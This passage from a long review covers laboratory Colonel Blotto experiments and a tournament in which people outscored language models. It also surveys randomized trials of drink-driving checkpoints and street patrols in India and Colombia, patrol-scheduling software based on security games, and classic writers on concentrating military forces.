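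Avrahami and Kareev made this into a game between players with unequal budgets. *Majoritarian Blotto Contests with Asymmetric Battlefields* (Montero, Possajennikov and colleagues, 2015) reports that the players responded to the difference in budgets much as the equilibrium predicts, although they knew no game theory. Chowdhury, Kovenock and Sheremeta (2011) report in *An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games* that the weaker players left some fronts empty, and found the same behaviour in their own experiment.

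Chowdhury and colleagues recruited 128 students at Purdue University and paired players who had 200 tokens with players who had 120. Each player divided their tokens among eight boxes, for 15 rounds under the winner-take-all rule and 15 under the lottery rule. A box was worth 12.5 cents to the stronger player and 25 cents to the weaker one. Half the students met a new opponent each round, and the others kept the same one.

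| Rule | Stronger player's equilibrium | Weaker player's equilibrium | Boxes the weaker player should win | Boxes the weaker player won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | A random amount from 0 to 50 in each box | Each box empty 40% of the time, otherwise a random amount up to 50 | 30% | 29% |
| Lottery | 25 in each box | 15 in each box | 37.5% | 36% |

Under the winner-take-all rule, the weaker players often left boxes empty, while the stronger players usually put something in every box. Only 0.5% of the amounts exceeded 50 tokens, the most either player puts in a box in equilibrium.

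Actual wins closely matched the predicted wins, but the amounts players chose are a better test of whether they followed the equilibrium. Against a stronger player who follows it, the weaker player wins 30% of the boxes with any allocation that puts at most 50 tokens in each, even a predictable 15 in every box. The chosen amounts fit the equilibrium less closely than the wins did, because both sides chose very small and moderately large amounts too often.

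Under the lottery rule, the amounts centred on 25 and 15 but varied widely around them. The stronger players chose the equilibrium amount about 45% of the time and the weaker players about a third of the time. These shares hardly changed between the first five rounds and the last five, although the variation shrank. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that luck made learning difficult, since a player could make the best choice and still lose the box.

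### Habits an opponent can exploit

Players who faced a new opponent each round often repeated their previous choices. Under the winner-take-all rule, the stronger players put exactly as many tokens in a box as in the previous round 52% of the time, and the weaker players 36% of the time. They also tended to put more tokens in a box they had just won, which Chowdhury and colleagues call the "hot box" effect.

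These habits did no harm when opponents changed, because the next opponent hadn't seen the previous rounds. Among the stronger players in that setting, the one who earned the most repeated 77 of a possible 112 amounts.

When the same two people played each other throughout, the repetition rate fell to 18% for stronger players and 24% for weaker ones, and the hot-box effect disappeared. Players in these pairs also won more boxes if they varied their amounts from round to round, up to a point. Nobody had told them to randomize, but they became less predictable when an opponent could watch them, which is also when being predictable hurts a player most.

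Players also kept a smaller habit of favouring the boxes on the left of the screen, although all eight boxes were worth the same. Under the winner-take-all rule, the stronger players put an average of 26 tokens in the first box and 22 in the last, while the weaker players put in 16 and 12. The cursor started in the first box each round, which may fully explain the habit.

### Fronts of unequal value

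Most of these experiments use identical fronts, so players decide only how many to contest and how heavily. Montero and colleagues also made one front worth more than the others. They recruited 148 students at the University of Nottingham and gave each player 120 tokens. Two players met for 45 rounds under the winner-take-all rule, and the player who won the higher total value of fronts earned 50 pence for the round.

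| Values of the fronts | First front's share of the total value | Equilibrium share of tokens on it | Actual share, all rounds | Actual share, last 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 33% | 33% | 35% | 34% |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 40% | 50% | 42% | 42% |
| 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 43% | 58% | 49% | 47% |

In the two unequal games, a player who wins the large front needs only one small front to win the game, while the opponent needs all of them. The large front should therefore get more than its proportional share of the tokens. Players gave it more than that in the five-front game, though much less than the equilibrium share, and stayed close to proportional division in the four-front game. They did not move closer to the equilibrium with experience in either game.

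Players also concentrated too much. A player in the three-front game needs two fronts and may be tempted to abandon the third. Players abandoned a front in 42% of their allocations, compared with about 7% in equilibrium. In the other two games, about 30% of the time they contested only as many fronts as they needed, compared with 6% and 8% in equilibrium.

A player who contests only two of the three fronts loses the game by losing either one. If an opponent always sends 60 tokens to each of two fronts chosen at random, the allocation (61, 58, 1) wins two-thirds of the time. The single token wins the third front whenever the opponent leaves it empty. Players seem to have learned something like this, because they contested every front increasingly often as the rounds went on. In the four- and five-front games, the share of allocations that contested every front approached the equilibrium figures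 of 76% and 64%.

Some players were better than others. If both players in a pair had followed the equilibrium, their win totals over 45 rounds would have differed by an average of 5.4 through chance alone. The actual difference averaged 6.8, and one player beat another by 34 rounds to 11. Players who varied their allocations more between rounds won more often in all three games.

Other experiments with unequal fronts had broadly similar results. In *Allocation of resources in asymmetric competitions* (2014), Avrahami, Kareev and colleagues had players contest eight fronts that differed in how likely they were to count. According to Montero and colleagues, these players sent more to the more valuable fronts, and their wins reflected their relative strength. Montero and colleagues also report that when Duffy and Matros ran an experiment with the lottery rule, in which players aimed for a majority,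 changes to the game affected allocations as predicted.

### Attacking one target or all of them

In the weakest-link games of the previous section, an attacker under the winner-take-all rule should strike at most one target, while one under the lottery rule should spread his force over all of them. *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks* (Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta, 2018) tested both predictions on 96 Purdue students. A defender earned 200 units of experimental money for holding all four targets, and an attacker earned either 40 or 80 for taking at least one. Both sides paid for every token they used, unlike in the Blotto experiments, where unspent tokens were worthless. Each student played 20 rounds with each of the two attacker prizes, met a new opponent every round, and changed roles halfway through each set of 20.

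Under the winner-take-all rule, attackers usually struck a single target, as the theory recommends. An earlier version of the paper, Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2010), reports that they did so more than 80% of the time. Under the lottery rule, the theory recommends striking all four targets, but attackers did so less than a quarter of the time. More than half the time, they struck one target or none.

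This mistake reduced the attacker's chance of success only modestly. With a prize of 40, an attacker under the lottery rule should send about 3.2 tokens to each of the four targets, and the defender should send about 16.1 to each. At least one attack then succeeds 52% of the time. If the attacker instead sends all of its roughly 13 tokens to one target, the chance is 44%. A player could easily miss a difference of that size over ten rounds in the same role.

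Kovenock and colleagues suggest that attackers found it natural to concentrate because one success was enough to win. The same habit could explain why attackers matched the equilibrium under the winner-take-all rule. If so, the habit only happened to coincide with the equilibrium, and an experiment that used only the winner-take-all rule would have made attackers look like better strategists than they were.

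When the attacker's prize rose from 40 to 80, attackers spent more and won more often, while defenders spent less, as the theory predicts under both rules. But both sides spent more than the equilibrium amounts throughout, as people commonly do in contests where they can keep what they don't spend.

### A tournament with 6,533 entries

Arad and Rubinstein (2012), in *Multi-Dimensional Iterative Reasoning in Action*, studied how people play a Blotto game for the first time. Their entrants were 4,605 students in game theory classes in 25 countries and 1,928 readers of the Israeli business newspaper *Calcalist*. Each entrant divided 120 troops among six fronts, and each entry played against every other entry in its tournament. The score was the average number of fronts won, and a tied front counted as a loss for both sides. The only prize was having one's name announced for finishing in the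 top three.

There are about 250 million possible allocations, far too many to compare. Arad and Rubinstein argue that people choose a few features of an allocation instead and reason about each in steps. One feature is the number of fronts to reinforce, meaning those that get more than the even share of 20 troops:

- The obvious starting point is 20 troops on every front.
- Someone who expects many even splits can send 24 troops to each of five fronts and win all five.
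- Someone who expects opponents to reinforce five fronts can send 30 to each of four and win about four.
- Someone who goes further and sends 40 to each of three fronts can win at most about three, even against opponents who reason less. The chain therefore stops being clearly useful.

| Fronts with more than 20 troops | Students choosing this | Students' average score | Readers choosing this | Readers' average score |
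|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 2.24 | 11% | 2.04 |
| 5 | 8% | 3.15 | 14% | 2.92 |
| 4 | 26% | 3.08 | 33% | 3.05 |
| 3 | 22% | 2.95 | 22% | 2.89 |
| 2 | 19% | 2.59 | 13% | 2.54 |
| 1 | 12% | 1.73 | 7% | 1.73 |

Entries with four or five strong fronts did best, and those that massed troops on one front did worst. Readers chose four or five strong fronts more often than students did, perhaps because the readers had just played two other games that reward reasoning in steps.

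Entrants also favored round numbers. About 60% of all amounts ended in zero, and 45% of entrants used only multiples of ten. Sending 21 or 31 troops therefore won many fronts with only one extra soldier on each. An entrant who expected others to do this could send 22 or 32, but far fewer did.

Entrants also treated identical fronts differently. They sent the most troops to the middle two of the six fronts and the fewest to the last. Among the students, 22% left the last front empty, twice the share who left the third or the fourth empty.

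The time entrants took to decide supports the idea that they reasoned in steps. Half the students who split evenly decided in under two minutes, while those who reinforced four fronts typically took more than three minutes. Slow decisions show that people were thinking but don't reveal their reasoning. Someone might choose four strong fronts without imagining an opponent who chose five.

### Beating a crowd and playing the equilibrium

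*An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* (Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski, 2024) reports that the winning entry was (31, 31, 31, 23, 2, 2). This was a good guess about what other people would do. Its four strong fronts narrowly beat the popular amounts of 30 and 20, and its twos beat opponents who send one soldier or none.

In the equilibrium that Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski construct, each player is equally likely to send any whole number of troops from 0 to 40 to a given front. Against such an opponent, any allocation that puts at most 40 troops on each front wins an average of 120/41, or about 2.93 fronts. The winning entry and the even split therefore do equally well against this opponent, although the even split averaged only 2.24 fronts against the students and 2.04 against the readers.

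The equilibrium strategy guarantees an average of at least 2.93 fronts against any opponent. It doesn't take advantage of other entrants' liking for round numbers, so it would be an odd choice for someone trying to finish first. The winning entry has no such guarantee, since an opponent who expected it could send (32, 32, 32, 24, 0, 0) and win four fronts to two.

A single entry is also very weak evidence of whether its author is playing an equilibrium strategy. Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski prove that every allocation with at most 40 troops on each front occurs in some equilibrium strategy, and they can rule out only some of the others, such as those that contest just one or two fronts. An entrant who submits one allocation also cannot show whether he would have randomized over many rounds.

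Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski also simulated two players who met 50 million times, each responding to how often the other had used each allocation. The tournament's winning entry was only the 272nd most common allocation in the simulation. The most common was the even split, which had done badly in the tournament. An allocation that works well against beginners may not work especially well against experienced opponents, and vice versa.

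### People against language models

In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) report on three tournaments they ran, which also show how much an entry's success depends on its opponents. Each entrant divided 100 campaign trips among nine fictional states, and whoever won more states won the match. Every entry played every other entry once, earning one point for a win and half a point for a draw. The human entrants were volunteers, mostly young men, recruited through YouTube and social networks in the autumn of 2025. The best won signed popular-science books, and the overall winner was offered lunch with the researchers.

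The first tournament had 205 valid entries, all from people. The second had 207 human entries and one from each of several language models. The third had 207 human entries and 207 from 26 models, most of which supplied between five and ten each. People could submit a different allocation to each tournament, and they learned from the entry form what kind of opponents to expect.

People took all the top ten places in both mixed tournaments. In the second tournament, people won an average of 4.52 states per match and the models won 4.36. In the third, the averages were 4.63 for people and 4.37 for the models.

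The most reliable pattern had five strong states, with more than 11 trips to each, and a few trips to each of the other four. The allocation (4, 13, 3, 17, 21, 3, 21, 5, 13) won the first two tournaments and came fourth in the third. A player needs five states to win a match and will often lose one of the strong ones. Sending three to five trips to each of the other states gives a good chance of winning a replacement, because many opponents send those states two trips or fewer.

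After accounting for entrants' age, education and field of study, Dagaev and colleagues found that this was the only pattern associated with higher scores in all three tournaments. About half the human entries had five strong states, compared with 19% of the model entries in the third tournament.

Winning more states did not always mean winning more matches. In the third tournament, the few people who chose seven or eight strong states had no reliable advantage in the standings over those who chose five, even though they won about 5.6 states per match compared with 4.9. A large win earned no more points than a win by a single state. For example, an entry with 12 or 13 trips to each of eight states beats an even split by eight states to one, but loses narrowly to an opponent with five stronger states.

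The models' entries were more alike than the human ones. In the third tournament, 85% of the amounts in the model entries ended in 0, 1 or 2, and 43% ended in 1. Many were close to 11 trips, which is about 100 divided by nine. In 27% of the model entries and 7% of the human entries, only one state received more than 11 trips, as happens when someone splits the trips as evenly as possible.

The models differed greatly from one another:

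| Model | Average points in the third tournament |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 294 |
| Grok 4 | 291 |
| GPT-5 | 277 |
| o3 | 268 |
| Qwen3-Max | 238 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 210 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 209 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 178 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67 |

Each match awards one point in total, so these averages and those of the other 17 models imply that the average human entry scored about 238 points and the average model entry about 175. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, GPT-5 and o3 did better than the average person, and Qwen3-Max did about equally well. Humans led on average partly because many of the models tested were small or older. Still, none of the models' entries reached the top ten, where every score was at least 340.

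All 26 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are for an older generation. The prompt also required a single answer in a fixed format, and the models had no practice rounds. Dagaev and colleagues acknowledge that different prompts, repeated attempts or feedback could have changed how the models played.

People made little use of what they knew about their opponents and hardly changed their allocations between tournaments, even when half the entrants were language models. Their advantage seems to have come from a sound general approach to the game. A planner who can predict an opponent's habits might do even better, but risks losing if the opponent has changed them.

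### Stakes, symmetry and single entries

Chowdhury and colleagues kept the players and budgets the same under both rules for winning a front, so they could show that the rule changes how people divide their tokens. It is harder to say whether the same people would behave this way as commanders or security planners.

The stakes were small. Students earned an average of about $15 an hour in the experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues and about $11 an hour in Nottingham, and tournament entrants earned no money. Arad and Rubinstein report that results from their website, where players compete only for recognition, are usually similar to those from paid laboratory experiments. This suggests that small payments matter little, but it cannot show how people would act if a mistake could kill people or end a career.

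Experiments with identical fronts leave out much of a real planner's work, which is judging what each place is worth and how easily it might fall. The Nottingham experiment suggests that people find this difficult even when the values are shown on screen, since participants still undervalued the large front after 30 rounds. A planner who has to estimate the values may make larger errors.

One-shot tournaments probably exaggerate how predictable people are. Players in the repeated experiments varied their allocations more when they faced the same opponent, and they learned to leave fewer fronts empty. Real attackers and defenders may have months to study each other, which would give them more reason to change their habits than 15 or 45 rounds in a laboratory.

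Every player in these experiments also knew the rule for winning each front, yet attackers in the weakest-link experiment tended to strike one target when they should have spread out. A real attacker who has to guess the rule may do the same. A defender of a weakest-link system should therefore prepare for a single heavy attack even when theory predicts many light ones. In the four-target example, protecting every target equally defends against both, and the single heavy attack is less likely to succeed than the many light ones.

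## Field trials and deployed patrol schedules

Unlike players in a laboratory game, who know both budgets and the rule for winning a front, drunk drivers and thieves have to find out where the police are. Whether police should keep returning to the worst place or move around depends partly on how quickly offenders learn this and how easily they can go elsewhere. Researchers tested this in India and Colombia by using lotteries to decide where police went.

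### Drink-driving checkpoints in Rajasthan

Police in the Indian state of Rajasthan rarely tested drivers for alcohol before a campaign that ran in two rounds, in 2010 and 2011. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of the campaign at 223 police stations. Each station's chief first named the three best local places to catch drunk drivers. A lottery then assigned 75 stations to hold all their checkpoints at the best place, 72 to rotate among the three on random days, and 76 to hold none. Both strategies concentrated resources, since a station held at most one checkpoint a night, but only the rotating stations randomised the place. In the larger second round, a separate lottery set the number of checkpoints at one, two or three a week.

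During the campaign and the 90 days after it, checkpoints of either kind reduced night accidents by 17% and night deaths by 25%. The paper's abstract attributes these falls to rotation, but its results section reports them as averages for all stations with checkpoints. Where local officers ran the checkpoints, rotation reduced night accidents by 35% and night deaths by 36%. If checkpoints run by special teams are included, as they are in the 17% figure, the fall in night accidents under rotation works out at about 30%. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Duflo, Banerjee and Keniston, 2019), an earlier draft, put the falls under rotation at 29% and 30%.

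Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect on accidents or deaths. The evidence for rotating them is stronger for accidents than for deaths. Accidents fell by an estimated 8% at fixed stations, and the difference between the two strategies is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.013). Deaths fell by an estimated 22% at fixed stations, but that estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from either zero or the 36% fall at rotating stations. An average station had about one night accident a month and one night death every two months, so even a large trial could measure the effect on deaths only roughly. Daytime accidents rose at rotating stations, by about half as many as night accidents fell. That rise may be due to chance, but some drivers may have started travelling earlier.

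Arrests suggest that drivers were avoiding the fixed checkpoints. Police caught about 10% more drunk drivers per night at rotating checkpoints than at fixed ones, although rotating checkpoints were at the second- and third-best places on most nights and should have caught fewer. The difference was not statistically significant. The number caught per night fell at fixed stations as checkpoints became more frequent and as the campaign went on, but hardly changed at rotating stations.

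The police held only 63% of the scheduled checkpoints that surveyors visited, and they skipped more at stations scheduled for three a week. But they were no more likely to skip fixed checkpoints than rotating ones, so the skipped checkpoints don't explain the difference in results between the two.

### How drivers learn

Banerjee and colleagues built a model of drivers' choices to work out what the police should have done. Each night, a driver who might drink chooses among three roads and staying at home. If d is the benefit of driving drunk on a road, π the driver's estimate of the probability that a campaign is under way, λ the probability of a checkpoint on that road during a campaign, and c the cost of meeting one, the trip is worth

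d − πλc.

A driver who meets a checkpoint knows that a campaign has begun, and becomes less sure that it is still going on after each trip without meeting one. For example, someone who is 80% sure of a campaign, and thinks that police would check this road every second night during one, is only 67% sure after one trip without seeing them. A driver who stays at home learns nothing about whether the campaign is still going on. Economists call this a *multi-armed bandit* problem, after a gambler who can find out how well a slot machine pays only by playing it.

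The model's best fit to the accidents and arrests implies that drivers thought a new campaign had about an even chance of ending within three nights. They estimated the nightly chance of a checkpoint during a campaign at 14.5% on the main road, 11.9% on the second and 6.2% on the third. A single trip on the main or third road could change their minds.

After the campaign, police held one last checkpoint at the second-best place in each area. Compared with stations that had held no earlier checkpoints, they caught 63% fewer drunk drivers there at rotating stations and 32% fewer at fixed stations, which had never checked that road before. The 32% figure is imprecise, but simple displacement would have produced an increase. Drivers' beliefs help to explain the fall. In the model, drivers who met police on the main road assumed that the second was also dangerous and eventually tried the third.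 Their move to the third road is an inference, because police held no final checkpoint there.

Banerjee and colleagues then used the model to find the best way to hold 20 checkpoints within 120 days.

| What drivers know | Best length of campaign | Share of checkpoints on main road | Fall in drunk driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only what Rajasthan's drivers believed at the start | 100 days | 40% | 67% |
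| The same, but police announce the start | 105 days | 40% | 72% |
| The usual length and odds of a campaign | 20 days | 90% | 97% |
| The usual length and odds, and police announce the start | More than 22 days | Anything from 5% to 95% | 100% |

Drivers who have never seen a campaign have to learn that police check every road and will keep doing so, which takes a long campaign spread fairly evenly across the roads. Drivers who already know the odds of meeting a checkpoint need only learn that a campaign has started. Most of them use the main road, so they find out fastest if police set up a burst of checkpoints there. Police still need to put the other 10% of checkpoints on the other two roads, because drivers would otherwise know that those roads had none.

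The 2019 draft recommended an 82-day campaign with 35% of the checkpoints on the main road for inexperienced drivers, and a 21-day campaign with 75% on the main road for experienced ones. The general advice is the same in both versions, but the exact numbers are not very reliable. They also apply only if police hold every planned checkpoint. If police skip as many as they did in Rajasthan, the best campaign for inexperienced drivers reduces drunk driving by only 25%.

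The predictions for experienced drivers need more caution because nobody in the trial had that experience. They also depend on how strongly drivers want to avoid a checkpoint. The model's estimate of this is so high that even a small risk keeps most people at home, but the standard error is almost as large as the estimate. The advice for inexperienced drivers is better supported because it resembles the rotation the police tried.

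### Doubled patrols in Bogotá

In 2016, Bogotá, Colombia, tested extra police patrols on particular streets. Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019), in *Place-based interventions at scale*, worked with the city to choose 1,919 stretches of street with moderate to high crime, each running from one intersection to the next. A lottery assigned 756 of them to eight months of extra patrols, which raised police time from 92 minutes a day to about 169. It also assigned 201 to better lighting and rubbish collection, and 75 got both.

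The city hired no new officers for this. Each patrol area had about 130 streets, and its officers doubled their time on at most two of them. Each of the other streets lost only about a minute of patrol time a day, so any extra crime there was unlikely to come from a lack of police.

Extra patrols reduced reported crime on the chosen streets by 13%, and better services reduced it by 18%, but neither result was statistically significant. On the tenth of streets with the most earlier crime, each measure reduced reported crime by about 25%, but these results weren't significant either. The police made no more arrests than usual, so any benefit came from discouraging offenders or sending them elsewhere.

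Reported crime on the 75 streets with both measures fell by 57% in the 2019 draft. The fall was 45.6% in the published version, according to *Micro Places*, a summary from CEBCP, a policing research centre at George Mason University. The fall could be a sign of increasing returns, with police and services achieving more together than separately. But by chance, the lottery assigned both measures to streets with unusually high crime, and the effect is significant only with a statistical correction for those differences.

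Blattman and colleagues also estimated the effect on crime within 250 metres of the chosen streets. Adding this to the direct effect gives the change for the whole city over eight months:

| Reported crimes | Best estimate of change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All crimes | +813 | −914 to +1,926 |
| Property crimes | +990 | −316 to +1,941 |
| Violent crimes | −177 | −894 to +347 |
| Homicides and sexual assaults | −60 | −176 to +56 |

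The best estimate is that there were about 100 fewer crimes on the chosen streets and about 900 more nearby. Every interval in the table includes zero, so the trial doesn't prove that the programme increased crime. It does show that the programme achieved little overall. The 2019 draft rules out a fall of more than 2–3% in the city's total crime, and the published version, *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021), rules out a fall of more than 2%.

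Successive drafts made more cautious claims about crime moving to nearby streets. In *Pushing Crime Around the Corner?*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2017) said they had shown that the effects on nearby streets outweighed the benefits on the chosen ones. The 2019 abstract said only that crime, especially property crime, had moved nearby, and highlighted suggestive evidence of a 5% fall in homicides and rapes. The published abstract leaves out that fall. A fall that large might justify the programme even if thefts rose, but the evidence for it is weak. The evidence that property and violent crime responded differently is somewhat stronger (p = 0.07).

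### Measuring crime that moves

Displacement is hard to measure because it can spread many crimes thinly over a large number of streets. Santiago Tobón, one of the Bogotá researchers, gave an example in an interview with Méndez Beck in *Priority Theme Spotlight*. Suppose police clear 50 streets that had 10 crimes each, and the crimes from each street spread evenly over 20 neighbouring streets. The fall from 10 crimes to none is obvious, but a rise of half a crime per street is easily lost in ordinary variation. A researcher might conclude that police had prevented 500 crimes when they had prevented none. In Bogotá, the estimated increase was only 0.017 crimes per nearby street, but it added up to nearly 900 crimes across about 52,000 such streets.

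Displacement also biases the usual comparison with unpatrolled streets. If a thief moves from a patrolled street to one in the comparison group, the crime counts as both a fall on the first street and a rise on the second, so patrols look twice as effective as they would if the thief had given up. Blattman and colleagues therefore compared the patrolled streets with streets farther away. If patrols had also reduced crime nearby, the usual comparison would have made them look less effective than they were.

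Distant streets are also mostly in quieter parts of the city, because a street in the crowded centre will be close to a patrolled one under almost any outcome of the lottery. A simple comparison of nearby and distant streets could therefore make patrols appear to cause crime that was there before they started. To correct for this, Blattman and colleagues calculated how likely each street was to end up near a patrol and gave more weight to streets that had been unlikely to end up in their group.

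Neighbouring streets also tend to be near the same patrols, so thousands of streets provide only as much independent evidence as a few dozen clusters. These clusters have no fixed boundaries, which Blattman and colleagues call "fuzzy clustering". Ordinary formulas for statistical significance don't account for this, so the researchers reran the lottery thousands of times on a computer to see how often chance alone would produce a result as large as the real one.

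Without these corrections, displacement would have looked much larger and highly statistically significant, but the corrected result for patrols had a p-value of 0.11. Another method, which counted how many patrolled streets were nearby, found no clear effect in either direction. Displacement in Bogotá is therefore plausible but unproven, and the trial provides stronger evidence for the limit on the total benefit.

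### Hot-spot policing elsewhere

Most earlier research was more favourable to concentrating police on "hot spots", the few streets with the most crime. Tobón reports that 5–6% of streets accounted for half of all reported crime in a sample of eight American and Israeli cities. Before the Bogotá trial, the streets with about a third of the city's crime got less than 8% of patrol time. Duflo and colleagues report that in a Minneapolis trial, roughly doubling patrols at hot spots reduced disorder there by 25–50%.

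Braga and Weisburd (2020) describe the main review of such studies, which concluded that hot-spot policing reduces crime where police use it and does not push crime into the surrounding area. In an earlier version of the review, 20 of 25 tests found improvements at the hot spots. Nearby areas often benefited too, which criminologists call *diffusion of benefits*. This may be because offenders don't know where the extra patrols stop, and some who would have travelled to a hot spot may give up altogether.

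Blattman and colleagues doubt that the evidence on nearby areas is as strong as it looks. The typical hot-spot study had fewer than 30 patrolled places, yet in one review, eight of 13 estimates of the effect on nearby areas had p-values below 0.001. The Bogotá trial, with almost 2,000 streets, never produced a p-value that low. They suspect that many studies didn't adequately account for small samples and clustering. Some also measured effects only one or two blocks away, or only after the extra patrols had ended.

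This is a good reason to trust the reviews less, but it doesn't show that their average is wrong. One review found an average benefit to nearby areas of 0.104 standard deviations, just inside Bogotá's 90% confidence interval. Of the nine larger hot-spot studies that Blattman and colleagues examined, six found benefits nearby and three found displacement.

A trial in Medellín, Colombia, also found benefits. Collazos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Hot spots policing in a high-crime environment*, identified 967 hot spots and assigned 384 of them to six months of extra patrols. They found no displacement of crime. Car thefts fell at nearby hot spots, assaults fell on other nearby streets, and car thefts across the city fell by an estimated 11%.

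### Why the results differ

Whether policing moves crime elsewhere may depend partly on the type of crime. Someone who steals phones for a living still needs money after seeing a police officer and can walk to the next street, while two drunk men who are about to fight may calm down and go home. Blattman and colleagues use this difference to explain why property crime seemed to move in Bogotá while violent crime did not. They also cite research finding that drug traffickers in Mexico moved to other municipalities when enforcement increased.

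But the pattern does not hold everywhere. In Medellín, extra patrols reduced car theft without moving it elsewhere. *Do Military Deployments Reduce Crime?* (2026) found that after National Guard troops were sent to Washington, DC, in August 2025, robberies, thefts and car thefts fell, homicides did not detectably change, and assaults with dangerous weapons increased. These results are nearly the reverse of Bogotá's, but they are weaker evidence than the Colombian trials because the study compared areas and years without random assignment.

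Some offenders can also find another place more easily than others. Tobón suggests that concentrated patrols work best against profit-seeking crime when the profits are tied to a few places. A pickpocket who depends on one crowded station has nowhere as good to go, while one in a busy shopping district can move to many similar streets. Two studies of round-the-clock police guards, in London and Buenos Aires, found no sign that crime had moved, but those guards provided far more policing than the extra 77 minutes of patrol a day in Bogotá.

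The length of a crackdown matters because offenders need time to notice it. If they learn slowly, police can do the most good by going straight to the worst place and leaving before offenders adapt. Drivers in Rajasthan learned quickly, and checkpoints in a single place soon lost much of their effect. In Bogotá, officers visited the same streets several times a day for eight months, so thieves had plenty of time to learn which streets to avoid. But Medellín's six months should have been long enough too, so time alone can't explain the difference between the two cities.

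Offenders can also adapt without moving. Banerjee and colleagues cite a study of Chilean fish sellers who learned to hide illegal sales from inspectors, especially when inspections were frequent. Rotating inspectors among markets might not help much against sellers who hide the fish instead of moving.

The choice between fixed and rotating patrols therefore depends on the offence. The case for rotation is stronger when offenders plan ahead, learn fast and have several similar places to go, as drunk drivers did in Rajasthan. Fixed patrols make more sense for sudden violence outside a particular bar, or for theft that is profitable in only one place. The Bogotá trial tested only fixed patrols, so it cannot show whether moving the extra officers among the same streets would have displaced less crime.

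### Patrol schedules based on security games

Security agencies in the United States have used software to set the probability of patrolling each target. Researchers at the University of Southern California developed the programs, which treat patrols as a security game against an attacker who knows those probabilities. Police at Los Angeles airport began using the first, ARMOR, in August 2007 to schedule their checkpoints and dog patrols. The Federal Air Marshal Service adopted IRIS in 2009 to assign marshals to flights, and the US Coast Guard began using PROTECT in 2011 to schedule boat patrols in the port of Boston.

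The developers tested these programs mostly in computer simulations. They compared the new schedules with simpler ones, such as giving every target the same chance of protection, and calculated how much damage a simulated attacker could do. Such tests can show that a program solves its game well and still works if the attacker makes mistakes, but not that the game describes real terrorists, because the researchers choose the attacker's behaviour and the value of each target.

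The evaluation in Boston went further. The developers compared the Coast Guard's patrols before and after the change, and a team playing attackers assessed the port's defences. This helped check whether the patrols looked less predictable to someone planning an attack. But the evaluation didn't include a similar port that kept its old schedule, and people pretending to be terrorists may not make the same choices as real ones.

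Attacks are too rare to show whether one patrol schedule works better than another. Suppose an airport could expect one attack every 20 years, and a better schedule halved the risk. The chance of ten years without an attack would rise only from 61% to 78%, so an attack-free decade would be weak evidence that the schedule worked. Arrests and seized weapons are more common but harder to interpret. In Rajasthan, fixed and rotating checkpoints caught similar numbers of drunk drivers, and only the accident records showed that rotation worked better.

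Claims that such schedules save money deserve the same caution. An agency can measure the staff hours saved on writing rosters, but the value of preventing attacks depends on assumptions about how likely they were. If an attack would cost $1 billion and the schedule reduces the risk by a fifth, it saves an average of $2 million a year when the yearly risk is 1%, but only $20,000 when the risk is one in 10,000. Mathews and Lowenberg cite an estimate that the extra spending on counterterrorism as a whole in 2002–03 produced only five to eight cents of benefit per dollar.

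The case for these schedules therefore rests mainly on theory. They avoid obvious patterns and give more protection to more valuable targets, which is sensible if attackers watch before they strike. The Rajasthan trial supports them indirectly, since it showed that people notice fixed enforcement and change their behaviour. But its rotation was simple and not based on a security game, so it cannot show how much the calculated odds add to ordinary unpredictability.

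### When terrorists change targets

Terrorists can also respond to better protection by choosing another kind of attack. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler studied records of attacks over time and, according to Mathews and Lowenberg, found that terrorists turned from hijacking aircraft to kidnapping after airports installed metal detectors. Later research by Patrick Brandt and Sandler found that terrorists also changed victims, attacking businesses and private individuals more often as governments and armed forces protected themselves better.

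These studies did not randomize which airports got detectors or when. Other events in the same years could have made kidnapping more attractive, so the size of the shift is less certain than it would be in a good trial. But the sequence is hard to explain if terrorists choose targets without regard to security.

A government that counted only the hijackings prevented by metal detectors would overestimate their benefit, because some attackers turn to kidnapping instead. The detectors could still be worth having, since a kidnapping usually endangers fewer people than the hijacking of a full airliner. In the security game, too, the defender often does best by making an attacker settle for a less valuable target. Displacement is harmful if the new attacks do more damage, and a planner can find this out only by tracking attacks of every kind.

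## The record of battles and campaigns

The evidence on concentration in war comes from campaigns that military writers chose as examples and from daily casualty figures for a few twentieth-century battles. Military history has nothing like the trials in Rajasthan and Colombia, because armies do not assign divisions to fronts at random.

### Clausewitz and Mahan on keeping forces together

Clausewitz thought the best strategy was to be very strong, first overall and then at the decisive point. But he warned that his rule of keeping forces together would have different effects in different wars. *Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) quotes two passages from him on numbers. In one he calls superior numbers the most important factor in an engagement, and in the other he denies that they are the whole secret of war.

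The American naval officer Alfred Thayer Mahan applied the principle of concentration to fleets. Like Clausewitz, he gave priority to destroying the enemy's main force, according to HistoryNet. He saw Russia's war with Japan in 1904–05 as a warning against dividing a fleet. Russia had split its battleships between the Pacific and the Baltic. Japan destroyed the Pacific squadron at Port Arthur and had months to refit before it destroyed the ships from the Baltic at Tsushima. Mahan wanted the United States to keep its battleships together in one ocean.

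### Corbett's case for dividing a fleet

In 1911 the British historian Julian Corbett complained in *Some Principles of Maritime Strategy* that critics had come to treat any division of a fleet as bad leadership. He distinguished concentration from what he called mass. A massed fleet sails together, which reveals its plans and limits where it can go. A concentrated fleet, in his sense, may cover a wide area in separate squadrons, as long as any two can join quickly and all can unite at a central point. A commander can therefore divide his ships at first and combine them only when the enemy moves.

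Corbett took this idea partly from Mahan, who wrote that concentrated ships were not "huddled together like a drove of sheep" and compared them to a fan that opens and shuts. So the two men disagreed less about dividing a fleet than their reputations suggest.

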